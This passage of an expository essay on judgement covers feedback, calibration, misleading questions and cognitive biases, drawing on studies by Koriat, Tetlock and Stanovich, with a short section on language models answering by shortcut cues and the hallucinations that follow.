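Accurate feedback can also mislead people about rare events. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on each trial, a person has about a 60% chance of not seeing it in 50 trials. A long run of safe outcomes is therefore weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022) note in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* that people who learn from repeated decisions tend to give too little weight to rare events. Researchers disagree about whether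 this is because people rely on small samples of their experience or because a minority of people are strongly short-sighted.

Harsher feedback does not always help either. In five experiments, Marquis and her co-authors varied how many points people lost for departing from the best decision. People did best when the penalties were intermediate.

Sometimes researchers can build a kind environment where none exists. Hogarth and Soyer let people watch a simulated random process produce one outcome after another, and then asked them probability questions that most people get wrong. Their answers were quite accurate. (Setting test questions with known answers is another way to create feedback.)

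### The manager who hires at random

Selective feedback can make someone with no skill look competent, even to himself. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and 70% of all applicants would do well if hired. The manager interviews everyone, but his impressions are worthless, so in effect he hires at random. On average, the results are:

| | Would do well | Would do badly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hired | 70 | 30 |
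| 900 rejected | 630 | 270 |

The manager sees that 70 of his 100 choices succeeded and concludes that he is a good judge of people. The same proportion of the rejected applicants would have succeeded, but he never sees them at work. Even if he chose slightly worse than at random, and only 60 of his choices succeeded, he would still see more successes than failures.

His record really tells him very little. Let *s* be the share of applicants he hires, *h* the share of those hired who do well, and *r* the share of those rejected who would have done well. The share *b* of all applicants who would do well is then

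$$b = sh + (1-s)r$$

He knows that *s* is 0.1 and *h* is 0.7, so *b* = 0.07 + 0.9*r*, but he doesn't know *b* or *r*. If *r* is 0, he was right to reject all 900. If *r* is 1, all 900 would have succeeded, and he'd have done better to hire any of them in place of his 30 failures. His skill depends on *h* − *r*, which could be anything from +70 to −30 percentage points. *Usefulness of Selection Devices* likewise notes that an employer knows how many people it turned down but not how many of them it turned down wrongly.

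The manager may also improve his apparent record. Kausel (2016) suggests that a manager who is certain a candidate will excel is more likely to offer a high salary and perks. If this generous treatment raises the success rate of new employees from 70% to 85%, he will credit his judgement with the extra 15 points too.

In 1978, Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model in which maintaining this kind of confidence depends on how often people receive positive and negative feedback and how much importance they attach to each. They also argued that people have difficulty looking for evidence against their own hypotheses. To get such evidence, the manager would have to do something unusual, such as hiring a few of the applicants he wanted to reject or finding out how the ones he rejected did elsewhere.

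Professional recruiters seem to learn little from experience about which methods work. Dakin and Armstrong (1989), in *Predicting job performance*, asked personnel consultants in New Zealand how well various selection tools predicted performance. The consultants said they used the tools they thought best, but their opinions were unrelated to the tools' measured validity. We would expect this result if selective feedback were to blame, though a survey of this kind can't prove that it was.

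University admissions pose a similar problem. Robyn Dawes, in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, discusses a sample of 111 graduate students whom faculty members later rated. Although the admissions committee had been making such judgements for years, its overall ratings accounted for only 4% of the variance in these later ratings. A simple, equally weighted sum of undergraduate grades, test scores and the selectivity of each student's college accounted for 23%. Both figures probably understate how well the methods would work on all applicants, since the committee had already rejected those it thought weakest.

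### Rain and pneumonia

*Is teaching a wicked game* quotes Hogarth's comparison of a meteorologist, who gets accurate and timely feedback on her forecasts, with an emergency-room physician, who has to decide quickly and whose feedback is often missing or biased. Studies of calibration in the two professions fit this contrast.

Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler analysed more than 17,000 rain forecasts that US government forecasters in Chicago made in the 1970s and found them well calibrated across the whole range of stated probabilities. In a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead, nine physicians estimated the probability of pneumonia for 1,531 patients with a cough. The study used chest X-rays to determine who had it. Of the patients whom the physicians considered 80% to 90% likely to have pneumonia, only about a fifth did.

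Factors other than feedback could also explain the difference. Rain is common and pneumonia is rare, so the physicians had far fewer positive cases to learn from. Forecasters also start from computer predictions. A physician who thinks missing a case is much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray may also state a high probability to justify the X-ray. But feedback would correct this habit only if someone recorded the stated probabilities and showed the record to the physicians, as weather services do for their forecasters.

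### Political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting experts' predictions about world events, such as the future of South Africa and whether Quebec would leave Canada. According to Macmillan Learning, the experts averaged 80% confidence across more than 27,000 predictions but were right less than 40% of the time. Many of the questions had three possible outcomes, so guessing would have been right about a third of the time on those. Kahneman and Klein report that on long-term questions the experts were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers.

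The experts did find out what happened, but many explained their mistakes away. Some who had predicted that Quebec would secede pointed out that the separatists almost won the referendum. People don't learn from a wrong answer if they can convince themselves it was nearly right, which is why Kahneman and Klein ask for feedback that is unequivocal as well as rapid.

Forecasting tournaments rule out most of those excuses. Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a series of them on questions about world politics and economics. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, who gave numerical probabilities and received scores as each question resolved. Volunteers randomly assigned to less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning had errors roughly 6% to 11% lower than the rest. The top 2% of forecasters in one year generally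 remained well ahead in later years, whereas most of them would have fallen back if they had merely been lucky.

Kahneman and Klein had described long-term political forecasting as practically a "zero-validity" environment, where skill is impossible. The tournaments show that people can learn to answer some shorter-term political questions, but they don't refute that claim, since most of their questions resolved within a year. It is harder to say how much of the skill came from feedback, because the best forecasters also had talent, training and often teammates.

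### How far calibration training carries over

People can be overconfident even when they have almost no evidence. In a 1977 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, participants had to say whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, and got 53% right. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that, across a series of such experiments, people were 65% to 70% confident when they were correct about half the time. More information doesn't necessarily reduce overconfidence. The same book describes a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp in which the gap between confidence and accuracy grew as people read more of a case history.

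Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then tried training participants in 11 sessions, each with 200 questions followed by detailed feedback on their calibration. Another experiment had three sessions. Calibration improved substantially, but nearly all the improvement came between the first session and the second. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, cite this work as evidence that training is of limited use for other tasks.

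The speed of the improvement suggests that participants learned something simple, probably to state less confidence on every question. That is worth learning, but it does little to improve resolution. Someone who lowers her confidence from 90% to 70% will still wrongly say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

### Good judgement without feedback

An astronomer can reliably predict an eclipse over a town that hasn't seen one for centuries, even though nobody has had feedback on eclipses there. Her theory has been tested on other eclipses and other planets, and nothing about the town should make a difference. When an answer relies on a theory, then, the check is whether the theory has made predictions that could have failed, and whether the new question lies within the range where they succeeded. The astronomer's example is no reason to trust an elegant theory that lacks such a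 record.

Other people claim to judge well because they have mastered a related task, and sometimes they are right. The best tournament forecasters did well on questions about many countries, including ones they had not studied. But a skill can fail to carry over even between similar-looking tasks, as it did in the calibration experiments and among the auditors who were good with accounts but poor with fraud. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel has unexpected damage to its heat shielding. Years of fighting ordinary fires would not have taught them how long such a building will stand.

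Anyone who appeals to transfer should be able to name the nearest task with a good record and say what it has in common with the new one. Sometimes refusing to answer is also a good sign in an expert. Weather forecasters and engineers typically resist questions outside their area, and Kahneman and Klein regard recognising an unfamiliar situation as a mark of real expertise. They add that people without expertise don't realise when they don't know something, so being willing to answer is no evidence of competence.

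### Rain tomorrow, an election and a school reform

A forecaster who predicts whether it will rain locally tomorrow can rely on strong short-term regularities in the weather, and she finds out hundreds of times a year whether it rained. Suppose she gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, and it rains on about half of them. If she were well calibrated, chance would usually move the result by only about 5 percentage points either way, so a 20-point gap would soon stand out. Because experience exposes errors like this, a person deciding whether to take an umbrella can accept an experienced forecaster's 70% more or less at face value. The same isn't true of her forecasts for hail, or for the weather on a particular day two months from now.

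Experience does little to correct wrong answers to the question *Which party will win the national election five years from now?* The result will be clear, but elections are too infrequent to teach anyone much, and nobody yet knows who the candidates will be or what will happen to the economy. A commentator might predict ten elections in a career. If he tossed a coin each time, he'd have a 17% chance of getting at least seven right, so about 17 of 100 such commentators would have a record that looked impressive. It makes sense to start from a base rate, such as how often the governing party has kept power over a similar period, and adjust it only a little. Someone who is 90% sure is almost certainly overconfident. But that is no reason to bet on the other party, because the check shows only that experience hasn't corrected his method, not which way the method errs.

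*Will a school reform raise pupils' earnings when they are 40?* The reform may well have a regular effect, but it takes decades to find out, and nobody sees how the same pupils would have done without it. The most enthusiastic schools may adopt it first and give it extra money and attention. Weaker pupils may leave, and their teachers then lose sight of them. Teachers also get quick feedback on behaviour and test scores, which can make them confident about earnings too. Their agreement that the reform works in the long run should count for little. A study that selected pupils by lottery, then followed those selected and those not selected into adulthood, would count for much more. Without one, classroom experience can support a firm opinion about how the reform affects lessons, but a forecast of earnings should cover a wide range that includes no effect.

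## Second check: do familiar cues point to the wrong answer?

When experience hasn't corrected a way of answering, the error could run in either direction. Knowing what the answer is based on helps us find out which. *Which lies further north, Toronto or Venice?* Someone who has never looked up the latitudes may remember that Toronto has long, snowy winters, or that Canada is a northern country and Italy a southern European one. Both facts suggest Toronto, but Venice is about 200 kilometres further north.

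The question comes from Koriat's *Can People Identify "Deceptive" or "Misleading" Items* (2017), which asks whether people can recognise such questions if warned. Inferring latitude from climate is reasonable, and it correctly places Stockholm north of Rome and Montreal north of Miami. It fails here because western Europe is much warmer than eastern North America at the same latitude. The second check is to find the cue behind an answer and ask whether the cue fails on that question.

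### How a sound method produces a confident error

In 1991 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting proposed a theory of how people choose between two answers when they don't know the right one (summarised in Koriat 2018, *When Reality Is Out of Focus*). According to the theory, people try one cue after another until one favours an answer. They might, for example, judge which of two cities has more inhabitants by asking whether only one has a famous football team. They choose the answer the cue favours, and their confidence equals the cue's *validity*, which is how often it is right when it distinguishes between the options.

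Suppose the city with the famous team is the larger one in 80% of such pairs. A person who has learned this from experience will be 80% sure each time, and she will be perfectly calibrated over all such pairs. But in the 20% where the smaller city has the famous team, she will get every question wrong with the same 80% confidence, and so will everyone else who relies on that cue. Thinking for longer won't help her unless it brings in other information.

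The psychologists William Brewer and Cristina Sampaio based misleading questions on two other habits people have when judging locations. People tend to place a city by the region it belongs to, so they judge that Minneapolis is south of Hamilton, Ontario, because the United States is south of Canada, but Minneapolis is actually north of Hamilton. They also tend to picture South America directly below North America, so they judge that Lima is west of Miami, when it is actually east.

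### Why confidence follows the popular answer

Psychologist Asher Koriat came to the subject through a 1975 study of his, which he recounts in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008). He showed people pairs of opposites from languages they didn't know, such as *chou* and *mei*, and asked which word meant "beautiful" and which meant "ugly". They were right 58% of the time, perhaps because some sounds suggest similar meanings to speakers of many languages. The puzzle was that they also seemed to know when they were right. Accuracy rose from 54% for answers they considered wild guesses to 66% for those they felt surest about.

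A year later, Koriat showed why people's confidence had tracked the accuracy of their guesses about an unknown language. The follow-up included many word pairs for which most people guess wrong, and on those pairs people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. They felt surer of whichever answer most people gave, which in the first study was usually the right one.

General-knowledge questions produced the same pattern. In the 2008 study, 41 students answered 105 questions, and a clear majority chose the wrong answer to 13 of them. On those 13 questions, average confidence was 69.2%, but only 22.9% of the answers were right. Students also gave the wrong answers faster than the right ones, so a feeling of ease did not mean an answer was right. The more knowledgeable half of the students showed the same pattern as the rest.

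Koriat later brought together 16 experiments from several research groups, covering tasks such as comparing the lengths of lines, recognising sentences and locating cities. In all 16, people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones on ordinary items, but the reverse was true on misleading items. In two of the experiments, the misleading items were words that people got wrong unusually often, though not most of the time. He then gave 120 students 138 items and used their answers to pick a balanced set of 124. Average confidence was 70.0% on the half that most people had got right and 69.8% on the half that most had got wrong, although accuracy was 68.6% on the first half and 31.0% on the second.

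He explains this by proposing that people who share a culture draw on much the same considerations, and that they are more confident the more consistently the ones that come to mind favour one answer. As a simple model, suppose 70% of these shared considerations favour Toronto. Each person recalls five at random, chooses the answer that most of them favour, and has confidence equal to the proportion that favour it.

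| Answer | Share of people | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 84% | 77% |
| Venice | 16% | 64% |

This calculation doesn't use the true latitudes, so the figures would be the same if Toronto really were further north. The model also explains why answering a question again is a weak test of the first answer. In the 2008 study, the students answered every question twice and repeated popular answers more consistently than unpopular ones.

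### What happens when two people discuss the question

If people who choose the popular answer tend to be more confident, then when two people disagree on a misleading question, the more confident one will usually be wrong. Koriat (2012) predicted from his model that two people would sometimes do substantially worse than one. In the Toronto example, if people pair up and adopt the more confident partner's answer, tossing a coin when they are equally sure, the share choosing Toronto rises from 84% to 90%.

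In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Koriat (2015) first tested the idea on imaginary pairs, by taking two people's separate answers and keeping the more confident one. This beat the better member of the pair on ordinary questions but reduced accuracy on misleading ones. Real discussion also improved decisions on ordinary questions and made them less accurate on misleading ones, both on a visual task and on general knowledge. It also increased people's confidence in their wrong decisions.

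Putting money at stake didn't help either. In another of Koriat's studies, people who could bet on their answers placed larger bets on the wrong answers to misleading questions, and lost money on them.

### Can people spot misleading questions when warned?

None of these people knew that some of the questions were misleading. In the 2017 study, Koriat told participants that most people had answered some of the items wrongly, and asked them which ones. He ran five experiments, all with students at Haifa.

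| Experiment | Items | Participants | Misleading items flagged | Other items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which line is longer, or which shape larger | 20 | 53.26% | 51.05% |
| 2 | The same, with exactly half misleading | 18 | 51.45% | 48.79% |
| 3 | Geography | 50 | 45.76% | 47.24% |
| 4 | Geography, with the right answer shown | 23 | 64.13% | 35.27% |
| 5 | Trick problems and ordinary problems | 22 | 45.45% | 20.00% |

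In Experiment 1, earlier participants had been right 82% of the time on the ordinary pairs and 25% of the time on the misleading ones, so there was a large difference to detect. The new participants could predict quite well which line or shape most people would choose, but they couldn't tell whether that choice was correct.

Experiment 2 ruled out two possible explanations for people's failure to spot misleading items. Koriat told participants that exactly half the items were misleading, and he matched the two halves so that about as many people agreed on the wrong answer to a misleading item as on the right answer to an ordinary one. He dropped two of the original 20 participants because they had called nearly everything misleading. The other 18 still flagged the two kinds of item almost equally often. When they then gave their own answers, they were right on 72% of the ordinary items and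 29% of the misleading ones, so looking for misleading items hadn't kept them from getting most of those items wrong.

The geography questions in Experiment 3 were less extreme. Participants averaged 38% correct on the 17 misleading questions and 61% on the 21 ordinary ones, and some questions may have ended up in their group by chance. Koriat therefore repeated the analysis with only the 8 most misleading questions and the 9 easiest. The students flagged 36% of the misleading ones and 41% of the easy ones, slightly worse than flagging at random.

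Experiment 4 used the same questions, but each participant saw the correct answer before deciding whether the question was misleading. The rates in the table are for the 8 most misleading and 9 easiest questions. Across all 38 questions, the gap was smaller but still clear, at 61% against 42%. Participants had five seconds to guess before the answer appeared, so they could presumably judge a question by whether they would have got it wrong themselves. Only someone who already has the answer, such as a quiz writer, has this advantage.

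The samples are small, so a slight ability to spot misleading items could have gone unnoticed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from Koriat's reported statistics, runs from about 7 percentage points in the wrong direction to 12 in the right one in Experiment 2, and from about 6 in the wrong direction to 4 in the right one in Experiment 3. These intervals are consistent with a weak ability to spot such items, but not with a difference close to the 29 points found in Experiment 4. The results also come only from students at one university, who answered a few dozen items of particular kinds.

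### When an error does give itself away

Experiment 5 used problems like this one. A frog falls into a well 30 metres deep. Each day it jumps up two metres, and each night it slides back one. How many days does it take to get out? Many people think the frog gains one metre a day and answer 30. The correct answer is 29, because the frog has climbed 28 metres after 28 days and nights and jumps the last two metres the next day.

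There were ten such trick problems, including the three in the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. The other ten problems required some calculation but had no tempting wrong answer. For example, if a book is fourth from the left and sixth from the right, how many books are on the shelf? (There are nine.) Participants had up to 20 seconds to say whether most people would get each problem wrong. When they later tried to solve the problems themselves, they got about 70% of the trick problems wrong, usually giving the same wrong answer, and only 14.5% of the others.

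Eighteen of the 22 participants flagged more trick problems than ordinary ones, so people can sometimes sense this kind of trap. They still missed more than half of the trick problems. It's also unclear what they were sensing. The frog problem reads like a riddle, and a person who has met riddles before may suspect it without knowing where the error lies. Others may have solved a problem during the 20 seconds, which would make them much like the people in Experiment 4. Participants who said they hadn't tried to solve the problems also flagged more trick problems than ordinary ones, but that relies on their own accounts. Koriat calls the comparison only suggestive.

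He explains the difference between the experiments by arguing that people can detect an error when the process that produces it differs from the one that would produce the right answer. On the frog problem, a quick impression suggests 30 and a step-by-step calculation gives 29, so a person may notice the conflict. With Toronto and Venice, people use only one process. They recall facts connected with latitude and infer the answer from them, exactly as they do for Stockholm and Rome, and the process feels the same when the answer is wrong.

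The psychologist Wim De Neys and others have found evidence of such conflicts even in people who give the wrong answer. On problems where a quick impression contradicts logic, these people take longer and are less confident than on similar problems with no contradiction. De Neys proposes that a logical intuition arises alongside the misleading one, and that people sense the clash without being able to say what is wrong. Koriat found a slight effect of a similar kind in Experiment 2, where confidence in the flagging decisions averaged 77.4% for misleading items and 79.2% for the others, but found no such difference in Experiment 3. An average gap of two points is far too small to help anyone decide about a single question.

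Attempts to make people more alert have had mixed results. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. People noticed the substitution more often when Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz printed the question in a hard-to-read font. But a later paper, *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems*, pooled experiments and found no such benefit. Slowing down can help only by giving a second process time to work, and most people have no second process ready for the Toronto and Venice question.

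### Are misleading questions just a product of how researchers choose them?

Koriat sought out misleading questions, and the psychologist Peter Juslin argued in 1994 that this kind of selection explains much of the overconfidence reported in psychology. He asked people to choose questions that would be a good test of someone's knowledge, and compared them with questions drawn at random from the same subject. Participants answered 62.8% of the chosen questions and 76.2% of the random ones correctly, and were strongly overconfident only on the chosen ones. Gigerenzer and his colleagues had found a larger difference in accuracy, with 52.9% correct on questions picked informally and 71.7% on a representative sample.

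This is a good objection to the claim that people are overconfident in general, and it changes how often we should expect a familiar cue to fail. But it doesn't explain the results of the warning experiments, which compared how often people flagged misleading items with how often they flagged ordinary ones. Adding more ordinary items to the test wouldn't by itself make the two kinds easier to tell apart.

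Misleading questions also turn up when nobody selects them. Students predicted which of two answers most of their peers would give to questions about preferences, beliefs and attitudes. The researchers hadn't tried to include difficult questions, but the majority prediction was still wrong on 10 of 60, 4 of 60 and 4 of 50 questions.

Koriat also argued that sampling questions at random can make people seem better at judging their own answers than they are, just as hand-picking questions can make them seem worse. In a random sample, the popular answer is usually right, so confidence that merely follows popularity will look like an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

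It therefore matters who chose a suspect question, and why. The football cue is right for 80% of pairs of cities, but if a quiz writer is four times as likely to use a pair on which it fails as one on which it works, it will be right on only half of her questions. An examiner who wants to separate good students from average ones may select questions in the same way, and so may a journalist who wants a surprising headline. A question that comes up during a journey or a job carries less of this risk.

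### Language models that follow the wrong cue

AI language models also learn from patterns in what people write, and researchers can question them more extensively than they could a human volunteer. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten openly available models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They also asked each model for each river's length. Comparing the lengths a model gave would have produced the right answer considerably more often than its direct choice did.

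The researchers tested three cues that might influence the choice: how famous each item was, which one the question mentioned first, and how closely its name was associated with words like "longest". They built comparisons in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. The order of mention had the largest effect. One small model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it tended to choose. Models were about 10% to 25% more likely to be right when the larger item was the more famous one, and about 5% to 15% more likely when the word association favoured it.

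Fame is a reasonable cue of the kind Gigerenzer described, since people talk about mountains partly because they are high. But a reasoner can also rely on a cue with no validity, such as the order in which rivers are named, which has nothing to do with their length. The larger models in the study behaved more sensibly than the smaller ones. They tended to use their own figures when those were accurate and fell back on the cues when they weren't. But all ten models were small compared with commercial systems, so the results may not apply to those.

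Stronger models can get everyday questions wrong. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk such a short distance, but the car has to be at the car wash. The researchers wrote 500 two-option questions of this type with the help of AI models. In one, a user asks whether to submit an original receipt or a copy to payroll. The right answer is a copy, because the payroll office scans receipts, while a toll agency will give a refund only for the original.

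| Model | Wrong answers out of 500 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 182 | 36.4% |

At least one of the four models failed on 211 of the questions, but few of these questions misled the models as a group. The models made 325 errors in total, so three or more of them failed on at most 57 questions. These rates are for particular versions of the models, which companies replace every few months.

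The same study used a larger set of questions to separate errors caused by ignorance from errors caused by misusing knowledge. Each of the 2,925 questions described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. The researchers also asked about the relevant facts in two separate queries. When Claude worked with little reasoning time, 61% of its errors were on questions for which it had answered both queries correctly. More reasoning reduced Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%. GPT's fell only slightly, from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini's rose slightly, from 2.5% to 3.2%.

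Hu and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong answers automatically, using a smaller model's responses. Given a wrong answer and a right one, methods that looked for signs of uncertainty picked out the wrong one 53% to 58% of the time, barely better than chance. A method that compared the answer with full profiles of both scientists succeeded almost 99% of the time. Similarly, people in Koriat's third and fourth experiments failed when they had only the question and did much better once they had the answer.

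Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, which suggests that the models weren't simply choosing the more famous name. The researchers suspect that particular associations, such as a link between a name and an award, caused the errors instead. They couldn't confirm this because they had no access to the models' training data.

### Naming the cue and finding another route

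Koriat's results suggest that trying to be suspicious in general is useless. His participants were suspicious of about half the items, but not the half that warranted it. Someone who is right on 80% of ordinary questions and reverses a random half of her answers will be right on only 50%, so she needs something specific to suspect.

She can start by naming the fact her answer depends on, then imagine that fact were different and see whether her answer changes. If Toronto had mild winters, would she still place it north of Venice? If not, she is relying on climate. With an AI model, a user can run this test by changing the question, for example by swapping the order of the two options or moving the car wash from 50 metres away to five kilometres. If the model switches from walking to driving when the distance increases, it was probably relying on distance. This test is better evidence than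 the model's own explanation because, as the guess about famous scientists shows, the cue that comes to mind may not be the one that produced the answer.

Next, she can look for cases where the cue fails, preferably ones whose answers she already knows. New York has colder winters than Rome but is further south. Montreal is colder than London and much further south. Boston is colder than Madrid and is further north. Two failures in three tries don't establish a rate, but they suggest that climate is a poor guide to latitude when the cities are on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Even without knowing the answer, anyone can see that the Toronto question compares cities on opposite sides of the Atlantic.

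Then she can look for a route to the answer that doesn't use the cue. For Toronto and Venice, she can recall that Toronto is at about the latitude of the French Riviera and that Venice is north of the Riviera. Recalling that lakes in Ontario freeze would only repeat the climate cue. In the other questions, she can work through the frog's last two days instead of dividing 30 by one, ask what has to be at the car wash when the washing starts, and write down both rivers' lengths before comparing them.

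The second route has to be able to produce a different answer. Lehmann and colleagues let three of their models reason step by step, and accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points. But in the sample of reasoning they read, the models often seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce figures to support it. People do this too. One precaution is to write down the figures, or have someone else supply them, before anybody proposes an answer.

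None of the experiments tested this procedure as a whole, and it won't work if every way of reaching an answer that a person can think of depends on the same cue. Even then, knowing where the cue comes from can change their answer. The capital is the largest city in most countries, but in only about a third of American states. Someone who remembered that New York City, Los Angeles and Chicago aren't state capitals would have had a reason to doubt that Philadelphia is one.

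## Third check: do more able reasoners answer better?

The third check needs only scores, whereas finding the cue behind an answer takes some insight into how people reach it. The check uses questions of the same kind with known answers, and compares how often stronger and weaker reasoners get them right, or how often one reasoner does so after a little thought and after a lot. If accuracy rises with ability, it is worth asking someone abler. If accuracy doesn't change, more ability doesn't help. If it falls, that suggests ability is helping people to apply a misleading cue.

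Comparing more and less able reasoners can miss a remedy that would help both. Suppose Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80% of people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. In *Rational and Irrational Thought* (Scientific American, 2009), the psychologist Keith Stanovich reports that people with high IQs are only slightly more likely than others to try both possibilities unprompted, but most people can do it when they are told to, or when "cannot be determined" isn't among the options.

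### Which biases shrink with intelligence

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, tested students for many well-known biases and compared the results with their cognitive ability. In seven studies they found many biases that did not correlate with ability, but in a further experiment they found several that did.

| Bias | What people do | Weaker in abler people? |
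|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Let an arbitrary number pull their estimate towards it | No |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss | No |
| Outcome bias | Judge a decision by how it turned out | No |
| Sunk-cost effect | Persist with something because they have already paid for it | No |
| Myside bias | Judge a case more kindly when it favours their own side | No |
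| Denominator neglect | Prefer 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 | Yes |
| Probability matching | Guess "red" 70% of the time when a light is red 70% of the time | Yes |
| Belief bias | Accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is true | Yes |
| Matching bias | Test a rule by checking only the things it mentions | Yes |

(Someone who always guesses "red" is right 70% of the time. Someone who matches the probabilities is right only 58% of the time, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.)

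Whether more intelligent people answer better can depend on the design of the experiment. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* describes framing, anchoring and several other classic effects as quite independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a problem. In one experiment of this kind, Stanovich and West found a bias that did not vary with intelligence. They told Americans about a car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. When the car was German, 78.4% favoured banning its sale in the United States, but when it was a Ford Explorer, only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it.

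In Stanovich and West's explanation of the pattern, a person who is to avoid an error must know the relevant rule, notice that the situation calls for it, and hold back her first response long enough to apply it. Intelligence tests mostly measure how well people carry out demanding reasoning after someone has told them to. That ability helps people apply a rule, but it helps much less with noticing that they need one. Even a very clever American who reads only about the German car has no reason to suspect that nationality is affecting her judgement.

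Matching bias is different, because the puzzle that reveals it obviously calls for logic, so abler people have a chance to use their ability. Four cards show A, K, 8 and 5. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must someone turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Around 90% of people get this wrong, and about half pick A and 8. The right cards are A and 5, since a vowel behind the 5 would break the rule and a consonant behind the 8 wouldn't.

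In other cases, people have never learned the rule. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Most people say that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has a 95% chance of having the disease. But among 1,000 people, the test would flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are healthy, so the chance is about 2%. A lesson in counting false positives would help more here than slightly higher intelligence. For the car question, it would help to swap the nationalities and see whether the answer changes. Only the card puzzle is a good one to give to a more able reasoner.

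Where intelligence does help, Stanovich puts its correlation with avoiding errors at about 0.20 to 0.35. If both scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.25 means that a person in the upper half for intelligence has a 58% chance of being in the upper half for avoiding errors.

Unreliable tests may partly explain why these correlations are weak. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies covering 41 biases and concluded that some still lack reliable measures. An unreliable test gives the same person different scores on different days, which weakens its correlation with other tests. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.4 for the bias test and 0.9 for the ability test, the observed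 correlation will be about 0.3.

Researchers can reduce this problem by combining several tests and estimating what they have in common. Burgoyne and colleagues did this in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (2021) and found that the two had a correlation of a little over 0.5. This is evidence against the claim that intelligence barely matters for rational thinking in general. It doesn't refute the findings that particular biases have little or no relation to intelligence, because only some of the rationality tests shared the common factor.

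Traits other than ability are worth comparing too. Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences*, gave 250 people seven tasks of this kind. Those who did well tended to reason better, to be less confident in their answers generally, and to want more certainty before acting on them.

### Seeing bias in other people

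Even if ability doesn't remove a bias, it might help people recognise that they have it. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), the psychologists Pronin, Lin and Ross studied the tendency to see more bias in others than in oneself. They gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75.

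Because Stanford students might really be less biased than the average American, the researchers asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The students rated their own bias at 5.05 and the average classmate's at 5.85. These figures can't both be right, because the students were the class. In a third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport showed the same tendency.

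The students were more modest about faults that eventually become obvious. For procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a job will take, they rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates, though the difference could have been chance. People find out when they miss a deadline, but they get no comparable feedback when they judge a proposal more harshly because a rival made it.

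In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich examined whether cleverer people are less prone to the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others. In the first of two studies, they asked 482 undergraduates about biases such as anchoring and framing. Students who scored higher on tests of ability and reflective thinking had, if anything, larger blind spots. The size of a student's blind spot generally did not predict performance on tests of actual bias, so there was little support for the idea that the abler students were right to think themselves less biased.

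West and his co-authors twice say that most biases are less common among abler people, and they present the bias blind spot as an exception. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points this out to correct a magazine account suggesting that intelligence makes people more biased, an idea some readers took away. Their result does mean that "I have thought about whether I'm biased, and I'm not" deserves no extra weight from a clever person.

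### The dispute over motivated numeracy

Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and two colleagues made a more alarming claim, that people who are good with numbers use their skill to protect their political beliefs. They called this "motivated numeracy". In their study, which they published in 2017, about 1,100 American adults read the results of an invented experiment on either a skin cream or gun control. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the kind of table they had to interpret:

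| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

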